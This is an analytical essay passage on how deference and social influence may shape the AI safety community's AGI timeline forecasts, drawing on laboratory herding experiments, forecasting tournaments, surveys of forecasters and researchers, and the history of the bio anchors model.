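Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, turned the cascade model into a game with two urns. Two thirds of the balls in urn A had one label, and two thirds in urn B had the other. The experimenters picked an urn by rolling a die. Six students then took turns drawing a ball in private, putting it back and announcing which urn they thought it came from. Students earned two dollars for a right answer.

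In 56 rounds of the basic version, the early announcements favored one urn strongly enough that a student with the opposite draw should have ignored her own draw. Cascades formed in 41 of those rounds (73%), and some settled on the wrong urn. Theory predicts that one cascade in five will be wrong if the second student always announces what she drew. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment, added a version that rewarded people for agreeing with others, and again saw substantial cascades.

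Later experiments suggest that people are less compliant. When economists used longer queues of players, cascades kept collapsing and re-forming, and when one reversed, it was usually from the wrong answer to the right one. Georg Weizsäcker pooled the data from 13 such experiments in *Do we follow others when we should?* and found that people follow others too little. Most players stuck with their own draw even when the evidence favoured going against it. The average player gave up her own evidence only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded two to one. Participants in network experiments have also failed to copy better-informed neighbours, mainly because they didn't trust them.

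This stubbornness costs the individual money but helps the people who choose after her, as it did when Ben overrated his own evidence. It also suggests that people don't give up their own judgement merely because several strangers disagree. They may defer more to a forecaster with a reputation, since distrust of strangers explains much of the stubbornness.

### Seeing other people's estimates

Timelines are numbers, so experiments with numerical estimates are a closer match than those where people choose between two urns. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, put 144 students in Zurich into twelve groups of twelve. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered six questions five times each, estimating quantities such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. Between rounds, they saw the group's average for two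 of the questions, everyone's individual estimates for another two, and nothing for the rest. The experimenters paid them for being close to the truth, so they earned nothing extra for agreeing with each other.

When the students could see other estimates, their own moved closer together, but the group's estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The right answer also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, so an observer had to include about one more estimate on each side of the middle to capture it. The students also became more confident than they did on questions where they saw no other estimates.

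Lorenz and colleagues measured the group's accuracy with the geometric mean, because a few wild guesses distort an ordinary average. The true number of murders was 198, but the ordinary average of the first guesses was 838, while their geometric mean was 174. The same problem arises with timelines, where one person who answers "in 500 years" can outweigh dozens who answer "in ten years".

Simon Farrell, a psychologist, objected in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd* (2011) that the students had in fact benefited. Their individual estimates improved after they saw other people's, and so did their earnings, which would make their extra confidence less foolish. Rauhut (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, accepted that individuals had improved but answered that the group could still be worse off. His argument rests on an identity:

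average squared error of individuals = squared error of the group's average + variance of the estimates

If the group's estimates move closer together while their average stays the same, individuals must become more accurate on average. Suppose three forecasters expect AGI in 2030, 2040 and 2050, and it arrives in 2045. After they talk, their estimates become 2038, 2040 and 2042. Their typical error (the square root of the average squared error) falls from 9.6 years to 5.3. But their average is still 2040, five years too early, and the true date now lies outside their range.

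Farrell is right that a forecaster who wants a better number for her own use should look at what others think, but Rauhut's concern applies to a grantmaker who consults all three forecasters. He would have learned more by asking them before they talked, when their range of 2030 to 2050 showed roughly how little they knew. The three have reason for some confidence, since their typical error has nearly halved. But their range has shrunk to a fifth of its former width, so anyone who judges certainty by agreement will become far too sure.

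### One person in the middle

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested whether it matters who sees whose estimates. They recruited people online to guess, for example, the calories in a meal, the pennies in a photograph or the share of a crowd wearing hats. Each group had forty members, who first answered alone and then revised their answers twice. In thirteen of the groups, every member saw the average estimate of four others. In another thirteen, one randomly chosen member saw the average of the other 39, who saw only that member's estimate.

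In the groups without a centre, the error of the average estimate fell by about 11%, from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations of the initial guesses. Twelve of the thirteen groups became more accurate after their members saw other estimates. The members' estimates also moved much closer together, so a group can become more accurate even as it loses diversity.

The groups improved because people whose first guesses were good tended to change them less, which drew the group towards them. In *Reply to Bruggeman* (2017), Becker and colleagues explain that the average of a decentralised group can improve when more accurate people put more weight on their own estimates. This result conflicts less with the Zurich experiment than the two papers' framing suggests. The Zurich groups were also decentralised, and their collective error also declined slightly. A sample of small groups could easily miss an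 improvement of 11%.

Becker (2018), in a dissertation of the same title, reports that with one person in the middle, the group's estimate was as likely to get worse as to get better. The outcome depended on her. Suppose the other 39 members expect AGI in 2045 on average, the person in the middle says 2031, and everyone moves halfway towards her. Their average becomes 2038. If AGI arrives in 2040, their error falls from five years to two, even though her own forecast was nine years out. If it arrives in 2050, their error rises from five years to twelve. She can help the others even if she is less accurate than they are, as long as she pulls them in the right direction.

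This is the closest experimental match to a community that follows a few forecasters, partly because the screen looked the same in both kinds of group. Members had no sign that the figure they saw was one person's guess rather than an average of four. Tom likewise had no sign that Mira's number was one person's guess.

Becker and colleagues chose the central person at random, whereas people in AI safety follow forecasters who have studied the subject for years. If the forecasters' influence reflects their accuracy, the community should do better than the groups in the experiment. The community also follows several forecasters rather than one, and their errors may partly cancel out if they don't rely on the same sources.

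Researchers disagree about how much the shape of the network matters. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property behind the wisdom of crowds. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants in total and concluded that the network's shape is not enough to predict the result, because its effect depends on how people's initial estimates are distributed. The 2031 example supports this conclusion, since the same influential person improves or worsens the forecast depending on where the others began. So evidence that the AI safety community follows a few people would show that its accuracy depends heavily on theirs, but not that the community is worse off for following them.

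### What bold forecasts cost stock analysts

Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, studied analysts who forecast company earnings for a living and so, unlike the participants in these experiments, had careers at stake. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. The same was true of forecasts that departed from the consensus, even when their accuracy was the same. A 1998 working paper by Hong, Kubik and Solomon found that older analysts strayed further from the consensus than younger ones and published their forecasts earlier.

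The theory of reputational herding predicts this pattern. People without an established reputation stay closer to the accepted number than established people do, because they risk more by departing from it. However, the data don't come from an experiment, and employers may have known things about the bold young analysts that accuracy statistics don't capture.

Employers may also prefer forecasters who err on the side of optimism. Hong and Kubik, in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that analysts who were more optimistic than the consensus had better career outcomes than equally accurate colleagues. Optimism mattered more, and accuracy less, to the careers of analysts who covered stocks their own firm was helping to sell. The same shift happened across the industry during the stock market mania of the late 1990s. Brokerages make money when clients buy shares, so they benefit from optimistic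 forecasts.

The parallel with AI needs its own evidence. A company that raises money on the promise of rapid progress benefits from short timelines, and so does a charity that raises money on the urgency of the danger. Analysts also find out within months whether they were right, so an accurate dissenter can prove herself in time to help her career. AGI forecasters don't have that chance, which may give them a stronger incentive to conform. On the other hand, a researcher with long timelines can take a job at a university where her colleagues share them, while an analyst's potential employers mostly watch the same consensus.

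### Four months of argument about AI

The closest thing to an experiment on AI forecasts is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran from June to October 2022. It brought together specialists in various threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants made and discussed forecasts in four stages. The organisers gave them incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved the accuracy of other people's forecasts.

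Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes a plan to combine specialists' knowledge with superforecasters' skill to produce a consensus, but the two groups did not reach one on most risks. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI over the long run, and that neither group materially changed the other's views. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

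The participants most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Karger and colleagues think this would be puzzling if the participants were simply pursuing the truth, but less so if people look for support for what they already believe when the risk of embarrassment is far away. The same participants also overestimated how worried other people were.

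Poor discussion may explain some of the failure. One participant recalled that only about a third of their group took part, and that the debate was barely better than on an ordinary internet forum. The institute therefore tried again in 2023 with fewer people and more intensive debate. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this "adversarial collaboration", a joint study by people who disagree. Eleven people who were concerned about AI and eleven sceptics spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for the sources of their disagreement. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

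These results are some evidence against the idea that people's views on AI change easily under the influence of those around them. Two months of close contact with intelligent opponents closed only about a fifth of the gap in percentage points. In relative terms, the concerned group's figure went from 250 times the sceptics' to about 170 times. However, the questions were about catastrophe rather than the date of AGI, and people may hold their views on the date less firmly.

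The participants were also the people least likely to conform, since most had settled opinions before they arrived and each side could regard the other as outsiders. For the AI safety community, the more relevant case is a newcomer with no firm opinion who joins a group she admires. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, an experiment on an anonymous discussion method, found that most of the learning came from people who had admitted they were undecided. If that holds for timelines, a few months in a fellowship could change a newcomer's median forecast by years without changing her mentor's. Conformity could even explain why the concerned participants held firm, since moving to the sceptics' side would have put them at odds with their own colleagues.

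Neither side's refusal to move shows which was right, but some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, and the two groups did about equally well overall. Both underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that they had assigned to the scores AI systems actually achieved on three tests:

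| Test | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

A specialist who had deferred to the superforecasters on these questions would have become less accurate. This is limited evidence in favour of the people who expected faster progress, because someone can be right about test scores in 2025 and wrong about when AI will do most human work or whether it will kill anyone.

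### What carries over to timelines

Most of the laboratory tasks had known answers. The participants were usually strangers and stood to win a few dollars. Becker's volunteers spent twelve minutes on the experiment. By contrast, a person who changes her AI timeline may leave a PhD, and she hears about the subject for years from friends, employers and housemates.

Given these differences, some of the findings should apply to AGI forecasters better than others. In Zurich, estimates converged and confidence grew before people learned the answers, and AGI forecasters don't know the answer yet either. But the improvement in Becker's leaderless groups depended on accurate people being more stubborn, which may not be true of AGI forecasters. One person may stick to a forecast of 2030 because she has built a careful model, and another because he gave up a career over that forecast. If the most stubborn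 people are merely the most committed, open discussion will pull the group towards their forecasts rather than the most accurate ones.

Social influence among experts isn't necessarily harmless or harmful. In 84 trials with 2,941 American clinicians, those who exchanged answers through a structured network made fewer errors on diagnosis and treatment than those who reflected alone. But doctors already know the right treatment for the cases used in these trials. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports that groups do badly on questions that many people answer confidently and wrongly. Nobody can yet tell whether the date of AGI is such a question.

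The experiments probably understate social pressure. Lorenz and colleagues deliberately excluded authority, competition and persuasion, and called the influence they tested mild. Becker cites a 1955 study in which Deutsch and Gerard had people give their judgements either anonymously or in sight of one another. People conformed in both cases, but much less when anonymous. In a shared office, everyone can see who disagrees. But some of the extra conformity may be only outward, which would distort what people say about timelines more than what they believe.

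### Asking before anyone has spoken

Despite their disagreements, these studies support collecting private estimates first. Lorenz and colleagues draw this lesson explicitly, and Becker's groups also began with each member answering alone. A research organisation surveying its staff's timelines could have everyone write down 10%, 50% and 90% dates before meeting to discuss them. It should keep these first estimates, because estimates made after the discussion can't show how much people originally disagreed.

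Discussion can improve group estimates. In a review of earlier work, Becker describes a 1973 experiment by Gustafson and colleagues in which talking improved estimates and written feedback did not. He also cites a 2018 study by Navajas and colleagues, in which small groups that debated a question gave more accurate answers than large crowds of people who answered alone. Talking lets people share their reasons as well as their numbers. However, the 1973 groups were very small, and practice may explain part of their improvement because they attempted the task several times.

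If the organisers want to share numbers, they should show all of them, without names. In Zurich, as students revised their estimates, the true value moved less towards the edge of the group's range when they saw every estimate than when they saw only the average. The Delphi method similarly collects anonymous estimates over several rounds and reports them back to the group, and gives the most senior person's estimate no more weight than anyone else's. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes relying more on people who barely change their estimates when they see what others think. That is riskier for timelines, because resistance may come from commitment rather than knowledge.

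Private estimates may not be independent, since everyone may have read the same forecast. Fellowships are better placed to collect independent estimates, because many of their members are new to the field. An organiser could ask incoming fellows for their timelines and which forecasts they have read before they arrive, then ask again three months later. Comparing the answers would separate selection effects from changes of mind after joining. The survey would have to be anonymous and come after admission, since applicants have a strong incentive to give the date they think their future mentor believes.

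## Surveys of whom people rely on and when they expect AGI

By October 2022, asking people for their timelines had become fashionable in the AI safety community. Clarke (2022) wrote in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* that he rarely heard anyone explain how they had arrived at a date, and that he suspected only a small fraction of those who answered had formed an independent impression. If so, people were probably treating each other's views as separate evidence when those views all came from "the same (e.g.) ten people".

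### The same ten people

Clarke expected this to make people overconfident. The community might think it had mostly answered the question because it kept hearing the same views. He also thought friends who talked mainly to each other would converge on similar dates for AGI without good reason.

One of his readers cited a rule that shows how large the overconfidence could be. If two people have independent evidence and both began at even odds, each should multiply their own odds by the other's. Suppose Tom thinks AGI by 2035 is 50% likely, and three colleagues each tell him 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. If their evidence is independent, he should multiply the three odds together, which gives almost 13 to 1, or about 93%. But if all three took the figure from one forecaster, he should stop at 70%. The reader wanted to ask people for a probability, show them someone else's, ask again, and see whether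 they moved by the right amount.

Another reader had tried to trace a belief of this kind in 2018. More than a dozen people said they expected AI to pass a certain threshold soon because clever people they trusted had told them so. A couple of those clever people had heard it from others and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hardly anyone could or would explain the reasoning, so the dozen opinions amounted to little more than one independent opinion. The prediction came true about a year later.

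Clarke proposed that people who report a timeline should say whom they are deferring to and how, and that people who ask for one should also ask where it came from. An honest answer might be that you spent half an hour putting your own numbers into somebody's model and haven't checked its assumptions, or that you have no view and don't know whom to trust. TsviBT later proposed much the same thing.

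The norm is hard to follow because people can defer without noticing. A commenter pointed out that when someone gives technical reasons for thinking AI is a certain number of years away, the listener may think she is weighing the reasons when she is really trusting the speaker. A speaker who wants to persuade her may also leave out the counterarguments. Another commenter described "anti-deference", which is no more independent than copying a friend. For example, people who dislike Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of deep learning, may shorten their timelines when he argues that AGI is far off.

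### Whom forum users named

Clarke's post also linked to a survey that Kokotajlo had suggested. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports the answers of 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, who named the people they deferred to most, second most and third most. They could also name themselves to indicate that they relied on their own independent impression.

The two most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, each given at least twice as often as any other. Cotra was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, and her "bio anchors" model estimates when training an AI will become affordable by comparing it with biological brains and evolution. Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky came next, each named roughly twice as often as anyone below them. When Clarke and his collaborator McCaffary gave three points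 for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, the order changed a little, but the same people stayed on top.

Clarke and McCaffary then grouped people whose views rest on similar assumptions. They put Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky in one group with the bio anchors model, and Yudkowsky in another with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded. So three of the five most-named forecasters shared much of their reasoning. A respondent who relied on all three had fewer independent forecasts than she might have thought, because forecasters who share reasoning tend to make the same errors. Clarke suspected that some of the people named less often also deferred to these groups, which would mean more deference than the answers show.

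Respondents named a wider variety of people than Clarke had expected, and more of them claimed a view of their own. They also gave less weight to Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and to surveys of AI experts than he had expected. Clarke approved of this. He thought many experts in those surveys had given inconsistent answers, and that researchers who build AI have no particular practice in predicting it.

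The number who claimed an independent view is probably too high. Clarke thought people might say they had an inside view because it is "cool" to have one. A reader added that anonymity wouldn't remove this bias, since people may not want to admit even to themselves that they have no view. The reader suggested that the survey measured whom people *claim* to defer to. One respondent later said they had perhaps been too eager to write "inside view". They were confused, disagreed with other people's methods, and had strong intuitions that came partly from spending time with a particular group. Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had "trickled down" through that group and influenced the respondent more than the methods behind them seemed to justify.

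Clarke's survey is the best direct evidence that members relied on a handful of forecasters, but it doesn't show how heavily. He asked whom respondents deferred to, but not how much or why, so someone who copied Cotra's median counts the same as someone who moved a few months towards it. He also didn't clearly distinguish deferring to an argument's author from having examined the argument, and anyone who saw the post could take part. Nobody appears to have repeated the survey. It describes the community a month before ChatGPT came out, and by the staff counts given earlier, most of the people working full-time at AI safety organisations in 2025 had joined since 2022.

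### What alignment researchers thought their colleagues believed

Deferring to the community's opinion requires knowing what that opinion is. In early 2024 AE Studio, an alignment research company, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. It recruited them through the same two forums and offered to donate $40 to charity for each participant. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. Participants rated how far they agreed with a series of statements, then how far they thought the community agreed.

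Most of the alignment researchers surveyed did not expect AGI within five years, but they predicted that other alignment researchers did. They misjudged their colleagues' views on superintelligence in the same way. A newcomer who adjusted her timeline to match what her colleagues seemed to believe would have moved towards a date that most of them thought was too early.

Kuran's theory would explain this result if people who expected AGI later were keeping quiet. But nobody needs to hide anything for a group to misjudge itself. A few prominent people with very short timelines might write most of the posts, while everyone else gets on with their work. The same researchers predicted quite accurately which research directions their colleagues found promising, so they weren't simply out of touch. But they wrongly expected colleagues to regard safety research and advancing AI's capabilities as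 incompatible, and to be less hopeful about making significant progress on alignment before AGI. In all these cases they attributed a starker view to the community than its members held. That looks to me-

though the survey can't settle it-more like a general reputation for gloom than like silence about timelines in particular.

The result is also weak evidence of how long these researchers' timelines were. Someone with a median of 2030 would have had a short timeline but would still have disagreed in early 2024 that AGI was coming within five years. In written comments, some participants described the community as small, insular and too influenced by a few thought leaders. AE Studio used a language model to summarise these comments and does not report how many people made this complaint.

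### Leaders before the 2026 summit

More recent forecasts come from the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field. In February 2026, before that year's summit, the organisers asked attendees when there would be a 50% chance that AGI had been developed. They defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing each job better and more cheaply than people. The automation had to be feasible, but employers didn't need to have adopted it. The published results cover the 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers.

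The median answer was 2033, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036. About 22% of respondents gave AGI at least even odds by 2030, and 73% by 2035. Some said they would have given earlier dates if physical jobs were excluded, and one said the difference would be one to three years. The latest median among the 59 respondents was 2045, so none had a long timeline by the convention adopted earlier.

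Even within this narrow range, views on how to allocate resources varied with people's forecasts. The organisers asked whether the community should direct more or fewer resources to various risks, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The average was −0.14 for takeover by misaligned AI, the risk most closely associated with the field. People with median forecasts of 2032 or earlier leaned towards more resources for this risk, and people with later medians leaned substantially towards fewer.

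It isn't clear why a difference of a few years in expected AGI dates should matter so much. Respondents with earlier dates also tended to think an existential catastrophe more likely, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). The question was also ambiguous. One critic guessed that some attendees voted for more of everything, while others assumed a fixed budget and so had to cut something. If the second group happened to have later dates, that would explain part of the split.

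### The guest list and the reading list

The same critic, a safety researcher, objected to presenting the results as the views of the field's leaders. He thought the organisers had chosen guests partly because they shared the outlook of a circle centred on effective altruism and two shared offices, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. The organisers had then put memos by high-status members of that circle on the reading list, polled the guests and reported that leaders agreed. He estimated that the circle represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk.

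The organiser who replied agreed that a summit about existential risk selected for certain beliefs, but thought the memos had mattered less than the critic implied. The organisers had highlighted some memos at first but soon ranked them by attendees' votes, and some of the highlighted ones did poorly. Many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, though the organiser lacked complete data on this. Disagreements over how the community spent its resources had partly prompted the survey, so many people would already have had opinions.

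Another commenter thought this reply missed the point, because people can care about existential risk without belonging to that circle. He listed five other groups, including the one around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and academics in machine learning. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five were decently represented at the summit. The commenter suggested a stricter test, whether the organisers had invited each group's fiercest critics of the consensus, and guessed that the summit would do moderately well on it.

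The complaint about memos has little bearing on the AGI dates, because it concerned the case for worrying about people using AI to seize power, the risk that attendees most wanted to give more resources. The guest list matters more to them. titotal, a forum writer sceptical of short timelines, pointed to the selection effect described earlier, and added that people who worry about present-day harms tend to call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to come. The organisers acknowledged that the results also exclude attendees who didn't agree to publication.

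### What people outside the community expect

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the fourth survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts invited authors from six leading conferences and journals, of whom 10% responded, and analysed 1,580 responses. The researchers' median forecast for when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

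When AI Impacts asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, however, the median answer was 2098. This makes little sense, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. AI Impacts doesn't know why the answers differ by 56 years, though the questions' definitions and wording may explain part of the gap. In 2023 the gap was 69 years.

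The Forecasting Research Institute has a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters. In spring 2026 it asked the panel about AI that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

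These medians exclude the 20% chance that the panel won't agree by 2100, whereas the summit's respondents gave a year by which AGI was as likely as not. Someone with the median expert's views would put the chance by 2050 at only 40%, half of 80%, and would reach 50% in about 2057, assuming the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. The fair comparison with the summit's 2033 is therefore a date in the late 2050s.

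The panel also predicted when its members would *agree* that AGI exists, which might be years after it arrives. Such questions are easy to misread. In an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to predict what other panelists would say, then misread the answers as probabilities of the outcomes themselves. A forecaster who is sure that progress will be slow may still expect a fifth of the panel to call it fast, without giving fast progress a 20% chance herself. titotal explained the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* thank the institute for correcting it.

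A looser definition of AGI can produce dates as early as the summit's, or earlier. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published on AI, according to Playtech's Romanian-language article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. About 22% said it already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five. Yet 52% thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have said both that it needs one and that it already exists or will within five years.

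| Who answered | When | Milestone | Middle answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 summit attendees | February 2026 | AI could do over 90% of 2025 job roles better and more cheaply | 2033 |
| Published AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Published AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Machines could do every occupation | 2098 |
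| Panel experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Panel superforecasters | April–May 2026 | As above | 2047, if before 2100 |
| 103 published AI researchers (Cybernews) | October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | Three to five years away |

### Fifty-nine medians and one forecaster's doubt

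The middle half of the summit's answers spans only five years, but Vasco Grilo, a frequent commenter on the EA Forum, argued that the survey understated the uncertainty about when AGI will come. He pointed to forecasts of superintelligence from January 2026. Kokotajlo's range from the 10th to the 90th percentile ran from 2027 to 2195, and his colleague Eli Lifland's ran from 2028 to 2165.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that these were different kinds of distribution. Kokotajlo's 168 years are the range of one person's uncertainty, while the summit's five years are the spread of many people's medians. If 59 people all held Kokotajlo's view, the spread of their medians would be zero, even though each person's range would still cover more than a century.

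Someone who trusts all the attendees equally should combine the two kinds of spread. If each attendee's own uncertainty has a standard deviation of ten years, and their central dates differ from one another with a standard deviation of four, the combined standard deviation is √(10² + 4²), or about 10.8 years. The published spread corresponds to the differences between attendees, but almost all of the uncertainty in this example comes from each attendee's own. The only sign of individual uncertainty in the summit results is an optional question, answered by 48 people, about the year by which AGI had a 25% chance of arriving. The median answer was 2030, which doesn't show how far the later half of each person's probability stretches.

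Grilo accepted the correction and offered a like-for-like comparison. Reading from a chart of AI Impacts' 2023 results, he estimated that the middle half of researchers' medians for full automation ran from about 2045 to some year after 2120. So the attendees did disagree with one another far less than AI researchers do. Another commenter attributed this to the change from "all" jobs to 90% of them, but Grilo thought the choice of respondents explained most of it.

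### Why the dates differ

The gap between the community and AI researchers depends heavily on how the question is worded. The summit's median is nine years earlier than the researchers' median for the question about tasks, and 65 years earlier than their median for the question about occupations. The summit asked about jobs, which resembles the question about occupations, but it let AI fail at up to a tenth of them, and the last few occupations could take decades. The difference between the summit and the panel is harder to attribute to the definition. The panel's AI must beat strong professionals in every office job, which should make its date later, but it doesn't have to do physical jobs such as plumbing or hairdressing, which should make the date earlier.

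The surveys were also taken at different times. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed moved from 2047 to 2042 in little more than a year. At that rate, they would have reached about 2037 by the time the summit's attendees answered, only four years later than the attendees' forecast, but nobody knows whether they did. Their earlier shift bears on the claim about deference, because most of them were outsiders with no reason to follow forecasters on LessWrong. Between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared, their median moved 12 years earlier. Superforecasters seem to have moved as well. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in 2022 they gave AGI a 25% chance by 2048, under a different definition. The 2026 panel's superforecasters imply about 40% by 2047.

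Selection could account for much of what remains. If Grilo read the chart correctly, about a quarter of the researchers in 2023 had medians before 2045, and every respondent at the summit had a median of 2045 or earlier. The summit could therefore have drawn its attendees from researchers who already had early medians, without anyone changing their mind. The comparison groups are also affected by selection. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field, which would make their dates too early. But according to Portfolio, AI Impacts' sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, who have been publishing less. 80,000 Hours thinks Metaculus, often cited as an outside view, draws forecasters who are unusually interested in AI.

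People in AI safety might also know something that others don't. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that 42% agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about". On a five-point scale of agreement, academics averaged 3.18 and safety researchers 1.86. Many of the experts didn't know the basic ideas of AI safety. 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different aims will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation.

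That is weak support for the community's dates. Instrumental convergence is a reason to fear AGI, but it has nothing to do with when AGI will arrive. The safety researchers were also somewhat less familiar than the others with the technical side of machine learning, which might help more with timing. The group was also very small, probably seven people, since all nine of their average scores are multiples of one-seventh. Field recruited most of them through a single safety fellowship.

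Forecasts that can already be checked are a better test of knowledge. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Experts predicted 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. While the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, up from about 1.5 hours when the survey began. Most of the predicted gain had happened with more than seven months of the year left. As in the persuasion tournament, people outside the community seem to have expected too little progress in the short run. This favours faster forecasts in general, but it doesn't establish whether 2033 is a better guess than 2042.

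The disagreement may be about what happens after the next few steps in AI development. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The researchers largely agreed that AI would get better at coding and mathematics and gradually turn from an assistant into an autonomous developer of AI, but they disagreed about what would happen after that. If safety researchers mostly expect such systems to speed up progress dramatically and others mostly don't, the two groups could have the same evidence about current AI and still give dates decades apart.

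Herding, selection and a shared reading of good evidence would each make the attendees' medians early and close together. Clarke's survey shows that members had common sources in 2022. But the alignment researchers in 2024 thought that most of their colleagues expected AGI within five years and still didn't expect it that soon themselves, which is hard to reconcile with strong pressure to adopt the group's view. Herding is therefore possible, but these surveys give little reason to think that it produced the gap.

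Social pressure could also lead respondents to give later dates. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* noticed that he had unintentionally given "uncharacteristically low" probabilities of transformative AI within ten years in two conversations with people who might find high ones off-putting. He had also felt uneasy about giving his real probabilities in a survey of safety and strategy researchers in August 2020. If others at the time understated their probabilities, early surveys made the community's timelines look longer than they were, and some of the apparent shortening since then came from people becoming willing to say what they already thought.

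## How the influential forecasts have moved since 2020

A few influential forecasters have published their median forecasts repeatedly since 2020, usually with reasons, so readers can see who moved first and what evidence they had. A single survey can't show this because it records beliefs at only one moment.

### Bio anchors

Ajeya Cotra, the forecaster forum users named most often in Clarke's survey, released her bio anchors report in 2020. It forecast "transformative AI", which she defined in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster. The world economy would double every two and a half years instead of every 25.

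Cotra's method estimates when a developer will be able to afford the computing needed to train a transformative AI with the techniques of 2020. Nobody knew how much computing that would take, so she used several guesses, or anchors, such as the computing done by a human brain or by all animal brains over the course of evolution. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she spread 90% of her probability over these anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. The amount a developer can afford grows each year as companies spend more, chips get cheaper and researchers find algorithms that need less computing for the same result.

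Forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend heavily on how fast computing grows. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, puts the growth Cotra expected at 3.6-fold a year, counting better algorithms as extra computing. The actual rate was about 10.7-fold. If AGI needs a trillion times as much computing as GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, reaching that level takes about 22 years at the rate Cotra expected and 12 years at the actual rate. Most of the difference comes from algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year, while Cotra had assumed about 30%. Correcting that assumption alone would shorten the 22 years to 13.

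Cotra had warned that she knew least about this part of the model. She had relied mainly on one paper about an image-recognition task on which researchers had already made most of the easy gains. When another analyst, John Crox, put recent data into a later version of the model, it gave an AGI date of about 2030.

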